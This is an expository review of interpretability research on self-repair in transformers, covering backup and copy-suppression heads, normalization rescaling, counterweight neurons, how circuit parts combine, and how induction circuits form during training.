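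Even when other layers restore a logit, they may not restore the other information that the removed layer supplied. For example, an attention layer might help the model predict "baseball" and also record that the text is about an athlete, which could matter several sentences later. If that layer were removed, another could make up the lost support for "baseball" without replacing the record. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the Hydra effect also replaces such features.

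In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly influenced those later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no influence on them, except for a few at the very top. Compensation is easiest to measure in these late layers, because they act directly on the next token. But whether a model keeps to a plan or a refusal over several paragraphs may depend more on earlier layers, where a component's direct effect on the next token is a poor guide to what it does.

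Experiments with damaged prompts examine whole answers, but they study a different kind of recovery. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the models often still answered correctly. The models themselves were intact and could use the remaining words to infer what was missing. A model that answers damaged prompts correctly might still fail when a layer is removed.

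## Compensation that needs no backup: rescaling, erasure and standing opposition

Compensation may be a response to damage, or it may be the network's ordinary computation continuing with a part missing. In the second case, a recovered logit is weak evidence that the network contains backup components. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but they became less sure after tracing part of it to the final normalization, which only divides the residual stream by a number.

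### Rescaling by the final normalization

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. This divisor is S in the intact run and S′ after an ablation. Direct effects are calculated with the divisor fixed at S, so they leave out any effect of a change in it.

The simplest case is a head with no later head or MLP layer to respond to its loss. Ablating it changes the sum behind the correct token's logit by ΔDE, the change in the head's direct effect, and the network then divides by S′ instead of S. The new logit is therefore (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

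Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's lost direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The head had contributed 0.50, so rescaling offsets 0.19 of the loss without any other component changing its output.

The ratio is usually above 1 because when a head strongly supports the right token, other components often do too, so the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output makes the stream smaller, and the smaller divisor magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It exceeded 1 on 91 percent of those tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

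Zero ablation can badly distort the result, because removing a single last-layer head can shrink the stream by about 5 percent. In the example above, the new logit would then be (10 − 0.5) / 0.95 = 10, and the head would appear to have no effect. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. The researchers recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

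Rescaling is also a poor kind of repair because it cannot change which token ranks first. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which only widens the top token's lead, even if the ablation has put a wrong token in first place.

To estimate how much rescaling matters in general, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalization. On the tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, normalization made up for around 30 percent of that effect across many layers of several models.

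The 30 percent is only a rough guide. Normalization often restores more than the head's direct effect on a token, and a few such tokens would dominate an average, so the researchers limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent. They note that the result could partly reflect normalization restoring more than the head's direct effect on 30 percent of tokens. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of self-repair.

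Rescaling does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Gong and colleagues recorded the divisor of every normalization step in the intact run and reused those values after removing the name movers. The known backups kept 81 percent of their growth in importance. Average growth among the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, which made the backups easier to pick out and raised the AUC of the co-ablation ranking from 0.941 to 0.983.

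### Heads that suppress copying

Erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote, also occurs in the intact network. McDougall and colleagues worked out one form in detail by studying head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers in the circuit for choosing between names.

They illustrate it with the text "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war". The process has three steps:

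1. Earlier components copy a word from the text and predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love", because the stream now contains a prediction of that word.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" with a higher probability.

The researchers call this copy suppression, and the head's weights show that it applies to most of the vocabulary. For 85 percent of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. In a simplified test of the attention weights, predicting a token made the head attend to that token more than to any other for 96 percent of the vocabulary.

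The researchers then deleted everything the head does except these two operations. On ordinary web text, the remainder reproduced 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

The name movers trigger the same suppression when they copy "Mary", which is why the two negative heads account for 39 percent of the self-repair in the name task. McDougall and colleagues calculated that share by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later components.

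The backup heads respond to the same signal in the opposite way:

| Head type | When a name mover copies "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup name mover | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Attends more, so raises it more |

Both responses help "Mary", but only the backup heads supply support for the name. The negative heads just stop subtracting.

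Models can also compensate for lost suppression. When head 10.7 lowers a token's score, less of that prediction reaches the other negative head, 11.10, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more.

Copy suppression is useful even when the network is undamaged. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. They do not know whether this is why such heads form.

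The 39 percent figure may not hold for larger models. Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also have copy-suppression heads, but these have weaker effects. On the name task, the models' heads do not divide into ones that support the right name and ones that oppose it.

### Neurons that stop erasing

MLP layers can erase too, and Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP layer, and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most for the loss. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure.

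A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the single strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined.

The neurons that repair a head vary from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16 percent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons are related to known neurons that each lower the scores of a particular group of related words. If so, which neurons appear to repair a head depends on what the head was predicting, and the network has no fixed set of repair neurons.

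Erasure is only part of what happens in these layers. About 40 percent of the neurons change a little after an ablation, and many of the changes cancel out. In Llama-7B, only the strongest repairing neuron typically opposed the correct token in the intact model, so the others must have compensated in another way.

### Telling a switch from a slope

Most of these experiments compare a model's behavior with and without a component. With only those two measurements, we can't tell whether a later component switches on after the removal or was responding in proportion all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied how much they removed.

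Their four models judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". For each model, the researchers kept the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598. The margin of a verdict is the average logit of the right answer's tokens (such as "true" and "True" for a true statement) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

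Reversing the signal from one or two neurons, called the core, reduces each model's verdict margin by 53 to 57 percent. If the verdict depended on the core alone, reversal would flip the margin completely, a fall of 200 percent, so much of the verdict reaches the output by other routes.

The researchers describe the core's signal by a number, λ. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. For the true statement, λ is 1 at an activation of 6, 0 at 4 and −1 at 2, where the signal is fully reversed. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, where λ is −2, so it would reverse the neuron's signal and double its strength rather than only remove it.

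At each dose, the researchers replaced a later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core adjusted by the same rule, and measured how far the margin fell. The fall is the component's contribution, and a negative value means that the component opposes the verdict. They propose that contributions follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core's signal is gone, and γ is the strength and direction of its response to that signal. If own = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. The table compares this component with a hypothetical one that switches on only after most of the signal is gone.

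| | λ = 1 (intact) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 (signal gone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional response | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Switch | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An experimenter who only deletes the signal sees the same change in both cases and might report a newly recruited backup. The intermediate dose distinguishes the two cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay, whose contribution falls as the core's signal weakens.

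They tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons but also individual output directions of attention heads and MLP layers. Using the weights alone, they chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. For 68 of the 81, the slope differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, a ratio that may not hold for components chosen in another way.

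A slope can be reliable even if the response is curved, so the researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. A gently curved line predicted the new points better. The evidence favors a gradual, nearly linear response over an abrupt switch, but it does not establish that the response is exactly linear. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off.

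Real counterweights are often less extreme than the worked example. The strongest one in Gemma 2 is a layer 38 neuron with an own value of about −0.22 and a γ of about −0.73. Its fitted contribution is −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 with the signal gone and +0.51 with the signal reversed. Removing the signal therefore eliminates most of the neuron's opposition but does not make it a supporter. The strongest counterweights in the other three models also have negative own values, so at λ = 0 they behave like the erasing neurons that Rushing and Nanda found.

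The weights partly predict how strong these responses are. The more closely a component's input weights align with the direction in which the core writes, the larger the magnitude of its γ tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This alignment does not predict whether γ is positive or negative. It also correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it does with γ, so it is not specific to γ. Still, it links the response to connections that existed before the intervention.

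Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. It also cannot turn opposition into support, because it only multiplies by a positive number. This is consistent with the earlier 30 percent estimate, because reversing a signal does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting it does.

The main limitation is the task, in which all four models gave a one-word verdict that the researchers read at a single token, and an unusually small core carried much of the signal. Behavior that unfolds over a long answer or depends on many weak signals might not follow the same rule.

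### The same test on the name-mover circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, and tested them on pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2, at −0.13. Four other heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups also followed the law, although one of them, 11.6, is not on Wang and colleagues' list. The third name mover, 10.0, which the experimenters had left free to respond, followed it too.

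The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response at first. Its response became nearly straight and much steeper when the researchers added 10.7 to the core, which kept 10.7 from responding freely. Head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that one negative head backs up the other.

The weights that determine where a head attends also predicted the size of its response (rank correlation 0.82), while the weights that determine what it copies did not. The evidence is modest because it covers only ten heads, but it is consistent with the explanation that name movers influence later heads by changing where those heads attend.

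Two backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response, even though head 10.6 tripled its direct contribution when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers. That experiment deleted three heads and measured direct effects, while this one altered the signal in two heads and measured total effects. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference for measuring contributions, all ten heads had reliable slopes. Whether a head counts as a counterweight therefore depends partly on the measurement.

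### Carrying repair without switching on

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail, while Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of a response that was already there. Their results are more compatible than these descriptions suggest.

The strongest evidence that the backups carry out repair is the freezing experiment, in which holding them at their intact outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. A counterweight would give the same kind of result. In the worked example, its contribution rises from −1 to +1 when the signal disappears. Freezing it at its intact output keeps the contribution at −1, so the margin is 2 lower than it would be without freezing. Freezing the imaginary switch lowers the margin by the same amount. The test therefore shows that a component's change in output affects the margin, but not what shape of response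 produced the change.

The Gemma neuron shows this in a real model. When the core's signal was fully reversed, overriding that neuron removed 31 percent of the remaining margin on true statements and 22 percent on false ones. The corresponding neuron in Llama 3 accounted for under 2 percent on true statements. A proportional response can therefore account for a substantial part of the repair or almost none of it.

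Compensation also looks proportional in Gong and colleagues' partial ablations. As they reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average damage from also ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. A line with own = 0.104 and γ = −0.057 matches all five values to within 0.001, if λ is the strength of the name movers' output. By this measure the backups are counterweights on average, even though they support the right name throughout. Individual heads could still switch on at different points, because each value is an average over eight heads.

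Even a perfectly dormant backup can respond in proportion to the damage. In the constructed example from the co-ablation paper, the backup contributes 1 − *q*, where *q* is the strength of the main heads. If *q* can take intermediate values, this is the dose law with own = 1 and γ = −1. The two terms cancel in the intact model, where *q* = 1, and the contribution grows steadily as the main heads weaken.

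A true switch, by contrast, would not respond to small losses, and its response would then jump as losses grew. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out such components elsewhere, and that finding one would count against their broader claim that compensation is generally a standing response.

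## Three ways in which parts combine

A backup head can take over some of a name mover's work, but neither head of the induction mechanism can make up for the loss of the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish such cases by how several components act on a later component that reads their output. They name three arrangements after logic gates:

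- Additive parts (ADDER): each part contributes its own share of the effect, whatever the others do.
- Alternative parts (OR): any one part is enough for the full effect.
- Jointly required parts (AND): the effect needs every part, and losing one removes nearly all of it.

A small change in the later component can turn one arrangement into another. Chen and colleagues show this with a toy transformer, adapted here. Two heads each write the number 1, and a later component reads their sum, *x*, which is 2 when both heads are present. The component's output is then also 2 in all three cases, which differ only in how the output rises with *x*.

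| Arrangement | Output | Loss without the first head | Loss without the second | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | *x* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternative | Rises to 2 at *x* = 1, then stays there | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Jointly required | Stays at 0 until *x* = 1, then rises to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The last column comes from this formula:

interaction = loss from removing both − (loss from removing the first + loss from removing the second)

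Real components usually fall between these extremes. On the name task, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together caused a loss 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each head alone. Nearly half of the joint loss therefore appears only when several of these heads are removed at once.

Testing pairs can still miss alternatives. If any one of three parts is enough, removing any two has no effect, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Performance drops only when all three are removed. To cover such cases, Gong and colleagues define a separate interaction for every set of components, but the number of sets doubles with each added component. Their co-ablation method avoids listing them all by measuring how much a candidate's effect grows after the main heads are removed. This growth reflects every interaction between the candidate and those heads.

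### Removing parts and restoring parts

Most automated searches for circuits work by removal. They replace the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from an altered text, and keep the connection if the output changes noticeably.

Suppose A and B are alternatives. A search that tests connections in turn first replaces A's signal, which changes nothing because B is enough, so the search discards A. When it then replaces B's signal, the effect disappears because A is already gone. The search therefore reports only B, though it would have reported only A if it had tested them in the opposite order.

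Restoration starts from a run on the altered text and puts the normal signals back. Restoring either of two alternatives brings back the effect, so this search finds both. But when A and B are both required, restoring A does nothing while B is still missing, so the search discards A and reports only B. Both kinds of search find additive parts.

Some faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of changing each connection, for all connections at once, as if the others stayed unchanged. These methods miss alternatives altogether when they estimate the effects of removing connections, and they miss jointly required parts when they estimate the effects of restoring them.

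Chen and colleagues used these blind spots to classify connections in GPT-2 Small. They ran both kinds of search and classed connections as jointly required if only removal found them, as alternatives if only restoration found them, and as additive if both did. To check the classes, they removed one or two connections into the same later component and measured how much effect that component still had on the model's output. The effect is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The interactions in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

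| Class | Both connections present | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Alternative | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| Jointly required | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |

The figures match the definitions closely. The check is not fully independent, because the searches had already selected connections partly by the effect of removing one. The classes also depend on the two searches keeping similar numbers of connections. If the removal search keeps many more, some additive connections will appear only in its results and look jointly required.

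A circuit that includes only one of several alternatives can still reproduce the behavior, but deleting that circuit leaves the other alternatives in place. In one test, Chen and colleagues deleted circuits of 5,000 connections that a gradient-based method had found for the name task. GPT-2 Small still chose the right name 29 percent of the time when the search had used removal alone, and 9 percent when the search had combined removal with restoration. Removal-only searches also varied more between random starts.

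The omission could matter to a developer who wants to delete a harmful ability. In a small experiment, a model reproduced harmful answers with 93 percent accuracy. Deleting the circuit found by one of two standard methods lowered this to 29 or 31 percent, depending on the method, while deleting the circuit found by the combined search lowered it to 13 percent.

### Interactions hidden in a single score

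The same difficulty affects the importance score of a single head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the standard score, the loss from removing a component, combines two quantities:

removal loss = restoration gain + dependence on the rest of the network

The restoration gain is the improvement from putting the component's normal output into a run on altered text. The dependence term is positive if the component depends on the rest of the network for its effect, and negative if the rest can replace it. For two jointly required parts in the earlier example, the loss from removing one is 2 and the gain from restoring one is 0, so the term is +2. For two alternatives, the loss is 0 and the gain is 2, so the term is −2. The pairwise interaction, which measures how much one part's removal loss grows when the other is gone, has the opposite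 signs.

The hidden term can be large, as it is for name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. Restoring this head raises the margin by 2.58, the largest gain of any head in the model, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. The difference of −2.28 reflects how the rest of the network changes the head's effect.

Ranking heads by restoration has the opposite problem. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank among the top 26 by removal loss, but only one ranks that high by restoration gain. The altered sentences contain no repeated name, so restoring a signal about a repeated name is of little use to the later heads in that run.

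The choice of altered text also affects how closely removal and restoration agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one and by the effect of restoring it. On a grammar task where the altered text changed one word from singular to plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the name task, it was 0.92 when the altered text swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

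Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this pattern with an upper limit on the size of the dependence term:

size of dependence ≤ change in the component × change in everything that bypasses it × maximum curvature

The first two factors measure how much the altered text changes the component's output and the signals that bypass the component, so they are small when the original and altered texts are similar. Curvature measures how far the later computation is from linear. If the later layers respond linearly, the curvature is zero and so is the dependence.

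Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable dependence between components in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Tests on such artificial models can therefore make circuit-finding methods look more reliable than they are.

In a trained model, the interaction can reverse a group's effect. Removing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small lowered the margin on the name task by 3.68, while removing just the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is present and subtract 1.08 when it is removed, so neither figure alone measures their importance.

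### How common each arrangement is

Chen and colleagues counted the three types of connection in GPT-2 Small on three tasks: the name task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and following "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". The table gives the counts for circuits of 1,000 connections. ACDC tests connections one at a time, EAP estimates their effects from gradients, and EdgePruning trains a setting for each connection that determines whether the connection stays.

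| Task | Method | Jointly required | Additive | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | ACDC | 259 | 312 | 429 |
| Name | EAP | 321 | 433 | 246 |
| Name | EdgePruning | 222 | 605 | 173 |
| Later year | ACDC | 243 | 356 | 401 |
| Later year | EAP | 306 | 518 | 176 |
| Later year | EdgePruning | 214 | 617 | 169 |
| Agreement | ACDC | 249 | 335 | 416 |
| Agreement | EAP | 314 | 527 | 159 |
| Agreement | EdgePruning | 194 | 627 | 179 |

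The proportions depend more on the method than on the task. Changing the method on a given task shifts the additive share by as much as 29 percentage points, while changing the task under a given method shifts it by less than 10. We therefore cannot infer from these counts what share of a language model is additive.

Part of the difference comes from how the methods score a connection. ACDC keeps every connection whose effect exceeds a threshold. EdgePruning tends to keep connections with large individual effects, so it is less likely to keep jointly required parts, which share a single effect. If two such connections together produce an effect of 0.8, each is credited with 0.4. Additive groups also had the largest total effect on the output, while the other two types had similar, smaller effects.

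The types also connected different things. Chen and colleagues examined this in the circuit that ACDC found for the name task:

- Jointly required connections usually came from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads needed signals from both duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads.
- Alternative connections almost always came from heads with the same function, usually in nearby layers. Several induction heads, for example, could supply the same S-inhibition head.
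- Additive connections often came from MLP layers and tended to span the greatest distances, combining the results of early and late layers. The contributions of the three name movers to the output also added together.

This fits the idea that a mechanism needs each of its steps but can have several components for the same step. The evidence comes from only one method and one task. The classification also leaves out other possible arrangements, such as a component that responds when exactly one of two signals is present.

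### Facts and sums built from partial answers

Direct contributions to a logit always add, so the more informative question is whether the components behind them work independently and supply different evidence. *Summing Up the Facts*, which proposes that models often work this way, examined 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. *Summing Up the Facts* identifies four sources of support for the right answer:

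| Source | What it promotes | Share of the correct logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many countries, including Italy | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both kinds of answer | 27% |
| MLP layers | Many countries, including Italy | 30% |

These shares leave out several components that suppressed the answer. "Italy" scores highest because it is both a country and a fact about the Colosseum, so every source promotes it. Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when the question asks for something else. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote much the same countries whatever the subject is.

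To test whether each source matters, the researchers cut its direct path to the output, which prevents later components from compensating. For questions about which country something is in, cutting one source raised the average prediction error by 207 percent (MLP layers) to 710 percent (relation heads). For questions about the main nutrient in a food, cutting the relation heads raised it by only 11 percent. These percentages cannot show whether the contributions add, because the error is not linear in the logit. Subject heads do much the same thing when the relation in the question changes, as do relation heads when the subject changes, which is better evidence that they act independently.

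*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes short problems such as "226 − 68 =". It found that about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough for nearly all of its performance. Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. The paper calls this combination a "bag of heuristics". An automated test matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one pattern.

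Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model usually still got the answer right because neurons for other patterns also supported the correct answer.

The model's mistakes also suggest that the neurons' combined effect matters. Problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer.

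Nikankin and colleagues followed these neurons through the training of Pythia-6.9B. The final set built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. At the stages they examined, the neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' total contribution. We would expect this if each neuron added to the set helped by itself. However, the model was already good at arithmetic at step 23,000, so the study does not show how the ability first appeared.

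A larger commercial model also splits addition into partial answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the approximate sum, while another works out its last digit. The second pathway includes a feature, a pattern of activity inside the network, that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The estimate narrows the answer to a range, and the last digit picks out 95 within it.

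Whether such pathways count as additive or jointly required can depend on what the researcher measures. *Summing Up the Facts* gives the example of a model that judges whether a number is divisible by 6. One mechanism adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always has a logit of 1.5. The mechanisms are additive in their effect on the logit, but both are required for the model to answer "true", because either one alone contributes only 1. Training usually works with probabilities, so it can reward either mechanism before the other exists.

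### Parallel endings on a shared stem

A single mechanism can combine these arrangements. In the name task, the name movers and their backups are partial alternatives at the last step, but both depend on the same S-inhibition heads for the signal about which name to avoid. The S-inhibition heads in turn rely on the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

The constructed example of a dormant backup can be extended to include the stem. As before, *q* is 1 when the main heads are present and *b* is 1 when the backup is present. If *s* is 1 when the stem works and 0 when it fails, then

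support = *s* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*)

The support is 1 if the stem and at least one ending work, and 0 if the stem fails, even with both endings intact. The real circuit follows this pattern less strictly, but removing the S-inhibition heads still does more than four times as much damage as removing the name movers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested every pairing of the four S-inhibition heads with the nine earlier heads in the stem. All 36 interactions were negative, as expected if each head is less useful without the other. Their strength ranged from −0.004 to −0.503, so no single pair is strictly required.

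At the last step, the same study found that only some of the backups act as alternatives to the name movers. Removing head 10.2 lowers the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name movers are gone. Head 11.2 lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 without the name movers, and heads 10.6 and 11.9 become somewhat more useful. But removing the name movers changes the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 by at most 0.02. Those three copy names much as the name movers do but are better described as additive, so heads with similar functions are not always alternatives.

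The sign of an interaction can also mislead unless both parts support the behavior. Negative name mover 10.7 lowers the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 without S-inhibition head 8.6. Head 10.7 depends on head 8.6, yet their interaction is positive, as it would be for alternatives, because removing 8.6 also reduces how much 10.7 lowers the margin.

Factual recall and arithmetic also appear to have shared stems. Earlier work cited in *Summing Up the Facts* found that early MLP layers gather facts about the subject at its last token. Subject heads and mixed heads both use this information, so damage to those layers would weaken both. Relation heads would still promote countries, but without singling out the correct one.

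Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads in Llama 3 8B copy the numbers and the operator to the position where the answer appears. The many heuristic neurons at that position depend on this information, so removing the heads that copy one of the numbers could disable a large share of them at once, while removing a single neuron might lower the answer's logit by only a fraction of a unit.

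A stem can also have alternatives, as when several induction heads provide input to the same S-inhibition head. So finding parallel parts at one step does not show how many other steps the behavior needs. That number also matters for learning, because an extra name mover adds little to this task until the model can compute which name to copy.

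## Why jointly required parts are slow to learn, and what parallel copies change

When a behavior needs several parts at once, gradient descent barely changes any of them at first. Parallel copies of a mechanism might help by giving training more places to start. A small calculation shows how long the delay can be and how much copies shorten it.

### A small model of the delay

The model below is an original illustration, not a published result. Let S be the strength of a behavior, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), and let the loss be ½(1 − S)². Training changes the strength of each part by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A part *a* then grows at this rate:

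growth rate of *a* = (1 − S) × (gain in S per unit of *a*)

With one additive part, S = *a* and the gain is 1. With three jointly required parts, S = *a* × *b* × *c* and the gain is *b* × *c*. If *b* and *c* are both 0.01, the gain is 0.0001, so *a* initially grows ten thousand times more slowly than the additive part.

The table gives the time until S reaches 0.5, in arbitrary units.

| Mechanism | Starting strength of each part | Time |
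|---|---|---|
| One additive part | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ten additive parts | 0 | 0.07 |
| Two jointly required parts | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Three jointly required parts | 0.01 | 99 |
| Ten identical copies of the three-part mechanism | 0.01 | 98 |
| Ten copies, one with a head start | 0.03 in one copy, 0.01 in the rest | 32 |

With two jointly required parts, each part grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it doubles about every 0.7 time units until S becomes large. With three, each part grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. Doubling from 0.01 to 0.02 takes 50 units, and the next two doublings take 25 and 12.5. After 95 units S is still below 0.01, and five units later it has reached 0.9. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, although the parts grow throughout.

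The starting strength matters much more with three parts than with two. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 2.3 units to the learning time for two parts, but raises it from 99 to about 999 for three. If all the parts of a product start at exactly zero, none of them ever grows, although an additive part can grow from zero.

### What copies add

Ten additive parts reach the halfway point ten times as fast as one, because each contributes from the beginning. Ten copies of the three-part mechanism shorten the time to the halfway point by only one unit out of 99. Each copy has to supply only a tenth of S, but its parts still have to strengthen one another, and the other nine copies don't speed that up.

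Copies help more when they start out different. The time falls to 32 if all three parts of one copy start at 0.03, but only to about 61 if just one of them does. With more copies, one is more likely to have a lucky start, but its parts still have to form jointly.

The parts of the other nine copies grow only from 0.010 to 0.015 by the time S approaches 1. They then stop growing because the lucky copy has left no error to reduce.

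The model omits several things that could change these times. Real training uses random samples of text, and the resulting noise can strengthen or weaken a part before it is useful. Separate paths can also share parts. If the ten copies share one of their three parts, the time falls from 98 to about 41 units, because all ten copies help to build the shared part. Training on another task may also build a part. If one of the three parts starts and stays at full strength, the other two need only 4.6 units. If two do, the third needs about 0.7. Language models learn many tasks at once, so existing parts could matter more than copies.

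### How the induction circuit forms

The best-studied real case is the induction circuit. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a measure of how well it uses earlier text. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture in ways that affected whether or when these heads could form, the improvement shifted to match. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the heads greatly reduced the ability.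 For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

The timing alone does not explain why the change is sudden. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Singh and colleagues, investigated this by supplying some steps of the mechanism ready-made and tracking how the network learned the rest. The network had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each input sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the two. The network had to output the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to use the examples in each sequence.

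The network first learned to guess between the two labels it had seen, which gave 50 percent accuracy. It stayed there for a while, then improved rapidly to 99.99 percent. To find the cause, the researchers replaced chosen activations with ideal values from the start of training, a method they call clamping.

| Steps supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop in loss over about 200,000 iterations |
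| One head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | A plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | A nearly smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | A smooth decline with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden change. One marks each position with the previous token, another matches the current token to those marks, and the third copies the label. Earlier researchers had concentrated on marking and matching and assumed that copying was easy.

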